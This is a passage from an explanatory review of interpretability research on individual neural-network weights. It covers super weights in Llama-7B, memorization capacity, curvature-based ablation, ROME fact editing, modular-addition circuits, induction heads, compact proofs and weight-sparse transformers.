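Rounding to 4 bits leaves 16 levels. For weights between −0.1 and 0.1, the levels are 0.013 apart, which preserves most of the differences between the weights. If the same group contains a single weight of 1.5, the gap between levels grows to 0.107, and all the ordinary weights are rounded to −0.1, 0.007 or 0.113.

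An exceptionally large weight can make rounding less accurate, whether or not the model needs that weight. Engineers get around this by storing some weights separately at full precision. *Cherry on Top* (Cui and Wang, 2024) did this for a small set of critical parameters and rounded the rest of Vicuna-1.5, a chat model, to 3 bits. The resulting model was competitive with the 16-bit version.

### How much information a weight holds

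If most of the digits can be removed, a weight must hold much less information than its storage size suggests. Two groups have measured how much by training models on data with a known information content. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented facts that each connect a name, an attribute and a value. The facts are random, so their information content depends only on the number of equally likely alternatives. A birthplace drawn from 256 equally likely cities carries 8 bits.

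Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored close to 2 bits per parameter, even when they had no MLP layers. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than Allen-Zhu and Li estimate for the English Wikipedia and textbooks together. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

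They also tested mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts. These used only 8.8% of their parameters for any one token, but their capacity was just 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary models of the same total size. The weights left idle for one token evidently store information used for other tokens.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed even the structure of facts and trained models on strings of random tokens. Such strings contain no pattern to learn, so any success at predicting them must come from memory. For a vocabulary of V equally likely tokens, the amount memorized is

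Σ ( log₂ V + log₂ p )

summed over all tokens, where p is the probability that the trained model gives to the correct one. With 2,048 possible tokens, each carries 11 bits. If the model gives the correct token a probability of ½, one bit of uncertainty remains and the model has memorized the other ten.

As the researchers enlarged the dataset, this total rose and then levelled off. The plateau was proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32 bits per weight instead of 16 raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83, so almost all of the extra bits went unused.

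*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they know, combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But the estimate varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with random labels and another family of transformers, and found 0.78 bits per parameter.

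All of these figures are averages. The researchers divided a total by the number of parameters, so the figures don't show where a model stores a particular fact, or that each weight holds an equal share. Perplexity largely misses what these figures measure. A pruned model could lose many rare facts while its average loss on ordinary text barely changed, because most of those facts come up in very few texts.

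### One weight that Llama-7B cannot lose

Despite so much redundancy, a single weight can matter a great deal. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such weight in Llama-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion parameters. It is in the third layer, in the second matrix of the MLP, and connects hidden unit 7,003 to coordinate 3,968 of the residual stream. The researchers set this weight to zero and, as a comparison, separately deleted 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than this one.

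| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Without the one "super weight" | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without it, but with the large activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Yu and colleagues say that removing the super weight raises perplexity by three orders of magnitude, although a factor of 214 is closer to two. The model can no longer write coherent text. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

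They found such weights in every model family they list, usually three or fewer per model and at most six. The weights were in the same positions in versions trained further as chat assistants.

### From the weight to the output

Each output of the MLP's second matrix is a sum of thousands of products, one for each hidden unit. In Llama-7B, the product of the super weight and one hidden unit's activation dominates one of these sums because both numbers are unusually large. This creates an enormous value in coordinate 3,968, which stays in the residual stream through the following layers because each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight, this value fell by 75%.

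*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why the hidden unit responds so strongly. It studies Llama 2 7B, the successor model, where the large values arise in the second layer, the same layer in which Yu and colleagues located that model's super weight. Each hidden unit computes g·σ(g)·u. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to 1, so the result is approximately g·u. In the units that respond strongly, the weights that produce g and those that produce u point in nearly the same direction. Both g and u are then proportional to s, the distance the token's vector extends in that direction, so the activation grows with s². If s is ten times as large for one token as for another, the activation is a hundred times as large.

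The token that triggers this is almost always the first token in a text, a punctuation mark or a line break. In all seven models tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced the large values when placed first. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same matrix to it in every text, which pushes its vector towards the direction that triggers the large values.

The next step is normalization. If one entry in a vector of 4,096 numbers is 1,000 and all others are about 1, the root mean square is about 15.7, so RMSNorm turns the large entry into 64 and the others into 0.06. This nearly erases whatever else the vector contained about the token, so the following layers receive almost identical inputs for any two such tokens, whichever words they were. Sun and colleagues say that the large values therefore work like additional parameters, since they supply the same vector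 in every text.

Attention heads can use a constant vector. A head's attention shares must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and in such cases many heads give most of their attention to the first token, called an attention sink. Near the end of the network, one or a few layers remove the spike by adding values of the same size and opposite sign.

How this changes the final probabilities is less clear. Without the super weight, the average probability in Llama-7B roughly doubled for "the", rose fivefold for a full stop and rose tenfold for a comma. Yu and colleagues conclude that the super weight suppresses such common, uninformative tokens. They also tested how much of its effect passes through the large activation, by deleting the weight and restoring the activation by hand. This recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, but reversed only about 10% of the increase in cross-entropy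 loss (the loss was 1.74 originally, 7.10 after the deletion and 6.58 after the repair). Most of the increase must have another cause, perhaps the removal of the weight's smaller effects on all the other tokens.

### Needing a weight and knowing what it does

Deleting the super weight shows that Llama-7B needs it, but researchers still disagree about parts of what the weight does, even after several further studies. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a condition behind one earlier explanation of the large activations holds in only a few models, and proposes a different mechanism. The connection to attention sinks is also disputed. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post on a company's blog, Wesel (2025) found that deleting super weights from a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3 reduced the attention on the first token, whereas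 he reads the work on Llama as denying such a link. The deletion also raised the probability of the end-of-message marker. The other mixture-of-experts models he tested also had large activations, but they still wrote coherent text after he deleted the weights that seemed responsible.

A trained model can also depend on a mechanism it could have done without. Sun and colleagues trained several models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. With the usual design, the largest activation was 3,818 and the perplexity was 10.1. Adding a normalization step after each attention and MLP block reduced the largest activation to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, to 9.8. Attention sinks formed in both models. The large activations therefore seem to be a by-product of the usual design rather than necessary for modeling language. Apple, where most of the super-weight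 team worked, lists as an open question how these weights gain their influence during training.

Llama-7B's super weight is a single weight only because of the coordinates used for the residual stream, which are arbitrary. A suitable rotation of those coordinates would spread it evenly over 4,096 entries, each 1/64 of its size, without changing any prediction. Deleting any one of these entries would then do little harm. The model's predictions depend on the vector that hidden unit 7,003 adds to the residual stream, which training happened to concentrate in one entry. Some quantization methods use rotations to undo this kind of concentration.

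### What size and gradients reveal

In July 2026, Subramanian and colleagues tested whether the importance of super weights makes training them an efficient way to adapt a model. They used OLMo, a family of models whose training data and code are public. They first repeated the deletions. Removing the two weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000, and the damage in four other models was similarly drastic.

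Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two largest weights of the matrices in question in five newer models, with no effect. In one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the deleted weights were larger than the largest in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83), so a weight's size is not enough to identify it as a super weight. Subramanian and colleagues also infer that not all models depend on super weights, but this test can't establish that, because they did not search the five models for large activations, which is how Yu and colleagues found super weights.

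In the training experiment, OLMo-1B correctly answered 60.7% of a set of four-choice science questions before training. Training only 100 to 8,192 selected weights, with all others frozen, lowered its score to about 25%, which is chance level. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix raised the score from 60.7% to 64.2%. LoRA, a standard method that adds a product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix and so changes all its entries together, raised it to 66.9%.

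Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the selected weights have values adapted to the network around them, and that changing only those weights disrupts this fit. That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, and the comparison with random positions comes from a single run. They are also inconsistent about whether they chose the trained weights by size or by large activations. They trained thousands of weights in a model for which Yu and colleagues list only two super weights, so most of the trained weights cannot be super weights in the original sense.

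A better guide than size is the effect that a deletion would have on the loss. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, score each weight by

−w · ∂L/∂w

One study scored each weight w by the change in loss predicted for setting w to zero if the loss continued along its present slope. It then deleted about 1,500 of the highest- or lowest-scoring weights, roughly one in two million, from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The model's score dropped almost to zero on most of the tests, which covered programming, mathematics and common sense. Deleting the same number of weights, chosen by size alone or by gradient alone, did less damage.

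Most of these weights are in the last layers, whereas super weights are usually in early ones, so a model can have several kinds of critical weight. The score predicted that something would break, but not how. One damaged model, asked how much money each child in a family received, repeated the name "Greg" endlessly.

### Deleting directions instead of entries

The slope is a poor guide where training has already succeeded. In the exclusive-or network, the loss for the outgoing weight v was (2 + v)². At the trained value of −2 the slope is zero, so the score of Datta and colleagues would also be zero for that loss, yet deleting the weight produces an error of 4. To predict this, one needs the curvature, i.e. how quickly the slope itself changes. For a single weight at the bottom of a valley the estimate is

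change in loss ≈ ½ · w² · ∂²L/∂w²

which gives ½ × 4 × 2 = 4, exactly right in this case.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, applied the idea to directions in a weight matrix rather than to its entries. They collected two kinds of statistics from about 20 million tokens: the directions v in which a matrix's inputs vary, and the directions u at its output to which the loss is sensitive. One can then write the matrix as a sum

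W = Σ Cᵢⱼ · uᵢvⱼᵀ

in which each uᵢvⱼᵀ is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row. It passes on only the part of the input that lies along vⱼ, and always in the direction uᵢ. The number Cᵢⱼ specifies how much of this rank-one matrix W contains. The curvature for the pair is approximately λᵢ·μⱼ, where μⱼ measures how strongly the inputs vary along vⱼ and λᵢ how sensitive the loss is along uᵢ. Rotating the residual stream rotates these directions too and leaves the numbers Cᵢⱼ unchanged, which is not true of the individual weights.

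Curvature should help to separate memorized passages from general skills, because the directions used for memorization are flatter when the loss is averaged over many texts. The loss on a single memorized passage curves sharply, since a small change in the weights spoils the recitation, but each passage depends on different directions. Suppose a general mechanism has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, while a memorized passage has a curvature of 100 in a direction that affects no other text. Averaged over all the texts, the curvature is 1 in the general direction and only 0.1 in the memorized one.

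Merullo and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 64 tokens from its training data, reproduced the next 48 exactly. In one MLP layer, the flatter half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

They then removed the flat directions from selected MLP matrices. The model recited far fewer passages, even among those that nobody had singled out for removal. It also got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts. It could still find facts in a text it was given, and its logical reasoning held up or even improved on some tests. Unlike logical reasoning, arithmetic evidently relies on narrow directions that few texts use. A deletion that looks safe on average can thus remove a specific ability, much as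 pruned classifiers failed on particular texts.

This is more informative than a list of important weights because it connects a group of directions with a type of task, but it doesn't explain how the model adds two numbers. The separation is also only partial, since both halves of the spectrum respond to both kinds of text. Merullo and colleagues consider memorization hard to pinpoint and probably widely distributed.

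### Rewriting a fact

Changing what a model states is a more demanding test than damaging it. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that can make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They first looked for where facts are located in the model, using a technique called causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored single activations from an undisturbed run and measured how far the answer recovered. In the MLPs, the strongest effects came from restoring middle-layer activations at the last token of the subject's name.

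ROME treats the second matrix W of such an MLP as a lookup table. The hidden activations k at the end of "Eiffel Tower" are the key, and the output Wk is the value stored under it. Gradient descent first finds a vector v that would make the model answer "Rome" if the MLP produced it. The method then changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (v − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C is the average of kkᵀ over many texts. The added term is a rank-one matrix. In the small language model's MLP it could alter all 2.4 million entries, but a column of 768 numbers and a row of 3,072 would determine it completely.

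An example with two hidden numbers shows what C is for. Suppose W returns its input unchanged, and the edit should make the key (1, 1) produce (1, 3) instead of (1, 1). If C is the identity matrix, the new matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 2). It gives (1, 3) for the key, but it also changes the output for another key, (1, 0), from (1, 0) to (1, 1). If the first hidden number is usually three times as large as the second, C has the values 9 and 1 on its diagonal. The rows become (1, 0) and (0.2, 2.8), and the output for (1, 0) is now (1, 0.2). The key still produces (1, 3), and the output changes less for the more common inputs, those like (1, 0), but more for inputs like (0, 1).

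A successful edit of this kind shows that changing the weights is enough to alter the model's answer, but not that the original fact was stored in them. The success of such edits had seemed to confirm that causal tracing finds where a model stores its facts. In 2023 Hase and colleagues tested this by editing facts in different layers, and found that an edit's success was almost unrelated to the strength of the tracing effect in that layer. Edits often worked well where tracing had found little, so tracing was close to useless for choosing a layer to edit. Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so an edit can insert a new answer in a layer that contributed little to the old one.

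Later methods have mainly improved control of side effects. AlphaEdit, from 2024, restricts the change to directions that a sample of other keys does not use. In the example, protecting the key (1, 0) gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 3), which produce (1, 3) for the edited key and leave the output for (1, 0) unchanged. Choosing which layer to edit remains a research problem. Datta and colleagues list several methods that use gradients to choose it, and they propose their own score, which ranks layers by how sensitive the loss is to each layer's weights. Using the score does not require knowing where the model stores the fact.

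## Small networks whose weights have been worked out in full

Deleting or editing a model's weights doesn't show how they produce an answer. Researchers have come closest to explaining this in small networks trained on a single simple task, where they can check every possible input.

### Adding by rotation

The best-known task is addition modulo 113, in which counting starts again at 0 after 112. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 226,000 weights to do this. The input is two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and the output is a score for every possible answer c. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the network eventually solved nearly all the others too.

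The network treats numbers as positions on a circle. For a frequency k, it represents a by the two coordinates

cos(w·a) and sin(w·a), where w = 2πk/113

Raising a by 1 moves the point by k/113 of a full turn, so after 113 steps the point is back where it started. Adding b means rotating the point further by the angle w·b, which follows from two identities taught in school:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

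sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The attention heads and the MLP compute these two values. The last matrices compare them with every candidate c, and the output score is approximately

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

with a positive constant αₖ for each frequency. The trained network uses only five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so all five cosines are 1. For 100 + 20, with every αₖ set to 1 for simplicity, three of the 113 scores are

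| Frequency | c = 7 (correct) | c = 8 | c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The wave at frequency 14 has nearly the same value at 7 and 15, because it repeats every 113/14, or about 8.07, numbers. The other waves repeat at different intervals, so a wrong answer that scores high on one frequency scores lower on others.

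### Checking the explanation against the weights

Nanda and colleagues began with the embedding matrix. For each coordinate, they used a Fourier transform to split the weights for the 113 numbers into waves of 56 possible frequencies. Only six frequencies had an appreciable size, and the later parts of the network used five of them. Rotating the residual stream can change any single weight in this matrix, but it would not change this result, because the waves run across the numbers and not across the coordinates, which are arbitrary.

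Multiplying the network's last two matrices gives a table that connects each of the 512 neurons to each of the 113 answers. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce this table with an error below 0.55% of its size. Along each of these directions, the MLP's activations follow cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), and these functions explain 93% to 98% of the variance. Most neurons' activations involve only one frequency.

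The ablations are also consistent with the explanation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores increased the loss considerably, while removing all the other frequencies reduced it by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among 113 answers. When they replaced the activations of 433 neurons with the values their formulas predict, accuracy didn't change and the loss rose by 3%.

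These tests are much stronger than the deletion tests on large models, because the researchers could say in advance what each part should compute and then replace that part with the formula.

### Clocks and pizzas

Different networks can solve the same task in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers to add modulo 59 and found two methods. An ordinary clock face, with 12 numbers 30 degrees apart, is enough to show both.

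The first method, called the clock, is the one that Nanda and colleagues described. To add 10 and 3, the network adds the angles 300° and 90°. The result is 390°, the same as 30°, which is the angle for 1. This requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention makes possible.

Zhong and colleagues also trained a network with all attention shares fixed and equal, so it can only average the two points. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30°, the position of the answer, 1. The numbers 4 and 9 also add up to 1. Their midpoint is on the opposite side, at 195°, but doubling that gives 390°, which is again 30°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. These lines cut the circle into slices, which is why the method is called "pizza".

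The two methods produce different scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.26 for 10 and 3. For opposite numbers such as 2 and 8 it is zero, so the midpoint does not identify a slice. A pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

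To find out which method a network used, Zhong and colleagues reduced its embeddings to a single circle and compared its output scores with the formula for each method. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 75%. Both networks had arranged the numbers in circles, so examining the embeddings alone would not have distinguished them. Changing the width of the network or the strength of attention could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks used several imperfect versions of the pizza method at once or no circles at all. Knowing a network's task, or even its embedding matrix, is therefore not enough to know what the remaining weights do.

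Later work made the distinction less clear. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the clock formula explains 98% of the variance in a pizza network's complete scores, while the pizza formula explains 86%. Most neurons in that network also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This second wave contributes most when a and b are opposite each other, which compensates for the pizza method's weakness there.

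*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 23 is the only number below 35 that leaves 3 when divided by 5 and 2 when divided by 7. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to roughly evenly spaced candidates. Frequency 14, for example, leaves both 7 and 15 as candidates. Only the right answer is a candidate for every frequency. At this level of description there is one algorithm, but predicting an individual weight requires the more detailed description, in which there are at least two.

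### What each neuron contributes

Nanda and colleagues had measured what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how ReLU turns one into the other. Yip and colleagues worked this out for pizza networks. Each neuron responds to a wave that is shifted by an angle φ, its phase, and writes to the answers in a wave with almost exactly twice that shift. The sum over all neurons then approximates the area under a curve:

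∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs once around the circle. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, in the way that schoolbooks introduce integration. If eight neurons had evenly spaced phases, the result for the right answer would be between 0.60 and 0.79, depending on a + b, instead of the exact ⅔. With 16 neurons it would be between 0.65 and 0.69. The network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely has 512 neurons for four frequencies, and its actual error is 3 to 5%.

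This also explains individual weights, most clearly in a network without attention that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained to add modulo 23. Each of its 512 neurons has 23 incoming weights, one for each number, and 23 outgoing weights, one for each answer:

incoming weight for the number j = α · cos(wj + φ)

outgoing weight for the answer j = β · cos(wj + 2φ)

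Four numbers (α, β, φ and the frequency) therefore describe all 46 weights of a neuron, and 2,048 numbers describe the network's 23,552 weights. One could explain why a particular weight is 0.3 by saying that the neuron's wave has that value at the corresponding number.

A single neuron gives a poor answer, because its output contains terms that depend on its phase and have nothing to do with the sum. Across many neurons with different phases these terms largely cancel. He and colleagues proved what remains in an idealized network that has evenly distributed phases and squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU. Up to a common factor, the score is

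−1 for every answer, plus p/2 for x + y, plus p/4 each for 2x and 2y

where x and y are the two inputs and p is 23. For 3 + 7, the correct answer 10 scores 10.5, the answers 6 and 14 score 4.75, and all others score −1. Nothing in the task suggests that the doubles 6 and 14 should come second. That prediction comes from the mechanism, and an explanation that only restated the task could not make it.

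Squaring can replace ReLU in this network because ReLU(x) equals half of x + |x|, and the contributions of x cancel across the neurons, leaving only those of |x|. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU with |x| or x² in the finished network, it still answered every question correctly. With x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance level.

They also explain where a neuron's frequency comes from. At first, the neuron's random weights contain a mixture of all frequencies. Each grows during training, but the one that starts out large, with its incoming and outgoing phases well aligned, grows fastest and comes to dominate the weights. The proof assumes small starting weights and the simplified nonlinearity. If the result also holds for ReLU, as the experiments suggest, a neuron's random starting weights determine which frequency it ends up with.

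The waves are visible only in suitable coordinates. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier researchers had found all frequencies, and no clear sparse structure, in networks that multiply modulo a prime number. The paper instead analyses the network in terms of discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Weights that look like noise may therefore have a simple pattern that nobody has thought to test for.

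### Induction heads

Language models also contain induction heads, which researchers first worked out in small transformers. An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, so after "A B C A" it raises the probability of B. It depends on an attention head in an earlier layer.

At each position, the earlier head attends to the previous token and copies its identity into the residual stream. The residual stream at B then encodes, in different directions, that the current token is B and that the previous one was A. In a later layer, the induction head turns the final A into a query that matches any key made from "the previous token was A". Suppose a match gives a score of 5 and everything else a score of 0.

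| Position | Token | Previous token | Score | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.98 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The head's value and output matrices then copy the token at the chosen position, B, to the final position in the text, which raises B's score as the next token.

One can read this from the weights without running the model. Single entries of the query and key matrices are arbitrary, but their product is not. Let E be the embedding matrix, let W_V′ and W_O′ belong to the earlier head, and let W_Q and W_K belong to the later one. If one leaves out normalization, the table

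E · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · (E · W_V′ · W_O′)ᵀ

gives the score for each combination of a current token with a previous token stored elsewhere. In an induction head, the entries on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same, are large. A second table, made from the embedding matrix, the later head's value and output matrices and the model's final matrix, also has a large diagonal, which means that attending to a token raises the score of the same token. Because only the match matters, the mechanism also works for sequences of tokens that never occurred in training.

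In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how training produces these matrices in a simplified transformer. They proved that the weights can move in only 19 independent directions during training, and found in experiments that three of these account for the appearance of the induction head. The time the induction head takes to appear grows with the square of the length of the text.

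It is less certain how much induction heads explain in large models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that they play a major part in in-context learning in general, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from the text it is given. The evidence is strongest for tasks close to copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers set the output of all induction heads to zero while language models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance level. A model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so something else must have contributed. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) points out that the theory behind induction heads covers attention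 but not the MLPs.

Two recent studies of small networks do include an MLP. *Assign and Add* (2026) examines a two-layer transformer that receives values for several variables and must add two of them. A modified induction head finds the value assigned to each variable, and an MLP adds the values using waves like those described above. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) reports that attention and MLPs divide the work similarly in a network with 16 attention heads, whose last MLP adds three numbers modulo 23. Mechanisms found separately can therefore also be parts of a larger mechanism, at least when the task combines the same parts.

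### Proofs as a measure of understanding

An explanation of a network can sound complete and still omit something important. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a strict test, using the explanation to prove how accurate the network is. Anyone can establish the accuracy by trying every input, but someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee a high accuracy with much less calculation.

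Gross and colleagues applied the test to transformers that receive four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The networks have one attention head and no MLP. The product of the query and key matrices shows that the head gives more attention to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so when the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 still receives 53% of the attention. The head then copies what it attends to. This explanation fits all 151 networks they trained, which have an average accuracy of 99.92%.

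| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Also use what each of them does | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same, with a cheaper error estimate for attention | 31.6% | 2 million | 4,000 |

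The last column gives roughly how many free numbers would still be needed to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation's assumptions were true. Proofs that use more of the explanation leave fewer free numbers and need less calculation, but they guarantee less.

The guarantee shrinks because the explanation is only approximately true. The product of the attention matrices consists almost entirely of one rank-one matrix, about 620 times as large as the next component, but the remainder is not zero, and a proof has to allow for its worst possible effect. Approximating the matrices separately, instead of approximating their product, gave a worthless bound because the possible errors multiply. Similarly, if each of four numbers may be off by 20%, their product may be off by 107%. In the trained networks the actual errors mostly cancel, but Gross and colleagues know of no short reason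 why they should, and suspect that often none exists.

Yip and colleagues ran into the same problem with the MLP in modular addition. The most they could guarantee with a practical amount of computation was an error of no more than 48 to 70%, depending on the frequency, although the actual error was 3 to 5%. They attribute the gap to an incomplete understanding of the numerical integration. Where the rectangles overlap in one place and are too sparse next to it, the two errors partly cancel, but they know of no efficient way to calculate by how much. Their explanation holds for many other networks. In 100 of 151 training runs, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides.

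A low bound can also show that an explanation is incomplete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) examined networks that combine two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had explained these networks in different ways. When Wu and colleagues turned one of these explanations into a proof, it guaranteed an accuracy of 0% for every network. Their own explanation, which combines observations from both teams, guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, and checking this took a third of the time needed to try all inputs. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. Many of these deviated from the explanation in specific ways, such as lacking neurons that it requires.

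The same study gives a reason to be careful with ablation. Supporters of the earlier explanation had intervened on the network and observed the changes they expected. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results again appeared to support it. An intervention can refute an explanation, but a successful one is fairly weak support. A high bound from a proof is strong support, while a low one may only mean that the proof was clumsy. The philosophical assessment *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) values compact proofs because they test both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

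### What carries over to language models

In every case where researchers explained a whole network, they knew the task before they looked at the weights. The data contained no errors or exceptions, and the researchers could try every input (12,769 for modular addition). The small language model has too many possible inputs to try, since the number of possible 512-token texts has 2,408 digits, and no formula gives the right next token. Trigonometry helped with modular addition because mathematicians already knew that it suits the problem, but nobody knows which mathematics, if any, suits the choice between "is" and "are".

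Some of the methods carry over to large models. One can still multiply attention matrices together, look for directions instead of single weights, and test whether a formula can replace a component. The specific mechanisms carry over less reliably. Induction heads also appear in large models, but a language model that adds two numbers in a sentence does not necessarily use the clock or pizza algorithm. The most serious obstacle is probably the unexplained remainder, which made proofs worthless even in a one-layer network, whereas Kimi K3 has 93 layers.

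Nanda and colleagues were cautious about larger models. Their analysis took much manual work, and their measurements apply only to this task. One of these measurements is still relevant to the study of new abilities. Their network learned its training examples early but failed on new ones for thousands of rounds of training, then improved suddenly, a pattern known as grokking. Using the five frequencies, they showed that the general method had been forming gradually long before the test results improved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls grokking the controlled setting in which such measures have worked most completely. But Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished network before they knew what to measure, and even then they could not predict when the improvement would come.

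## Networks trained so that most weights are zero

Researchers can influence how training arranges a language model's weights, even though language has no single formula like the one for modular addition. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced nearly all the weights of small language models to be zero. Each neuron therefore connects to only some coordinates of the residual stream, sometimes few enough for a person to follow each connection.

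### Keeping only the largest weights

Training runs as usual, with one extra operation after every step of gradient descent. The program keeps a certain share of the entries in each matrix, those furthest from zero, and sets the others to zero. It still computes derivatives for the zeroed weights, so one of them can return if a later step moves it further from zero than a weight that was kept. The share starts at 100% and falls steadily, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models it ends at about one weight in a thousand. The program also limits activations, though less severely, by keeping only the largest quarter of them at many points in the network.

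Most of the models have eight layers, a residual stream of 2,048 coordinates and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. They learned from Python code that other OpenAI models had written. One table is exempt from the limit on weights. For each current token, it adds a fixed score to every possible next token, so the sparse weights don't have to memorize which tokens often follow each other. (Mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3 also go by the name "sparse", but nearly all their weights are nonzero.)

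The zeros give the coordinates of the residual stream a meaning that they lack in an ordinary model, where rotated coordinates work equally well. In a sparse model, a rotation could turn a row with ten nonzero weights into one with 2,048, far more than the limit allows. Training therefore fixes particular coordinates, which Gao and colleagues call channels, and a single weight connects one channel to one neuron.

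### How a model closes a quotation mark

To measure how readable the models are, the team wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one task, the model has to close a string with `")` if it opened with `("`, and with `')` if it opened with `('`. For each task, the team looked for the smallest circuit that solves it.

A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a single entry of an attention head's query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search gives each node a switch. A node that is switched off always has its average activation over the training text, whatever the input. Gradient descent then adjusts the switches to minimize

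task loss + k · (number of nodes switched on)

where k sets the price of a node. A switch has no slope, since it is either on or off, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. The search aims for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86 for the right token.

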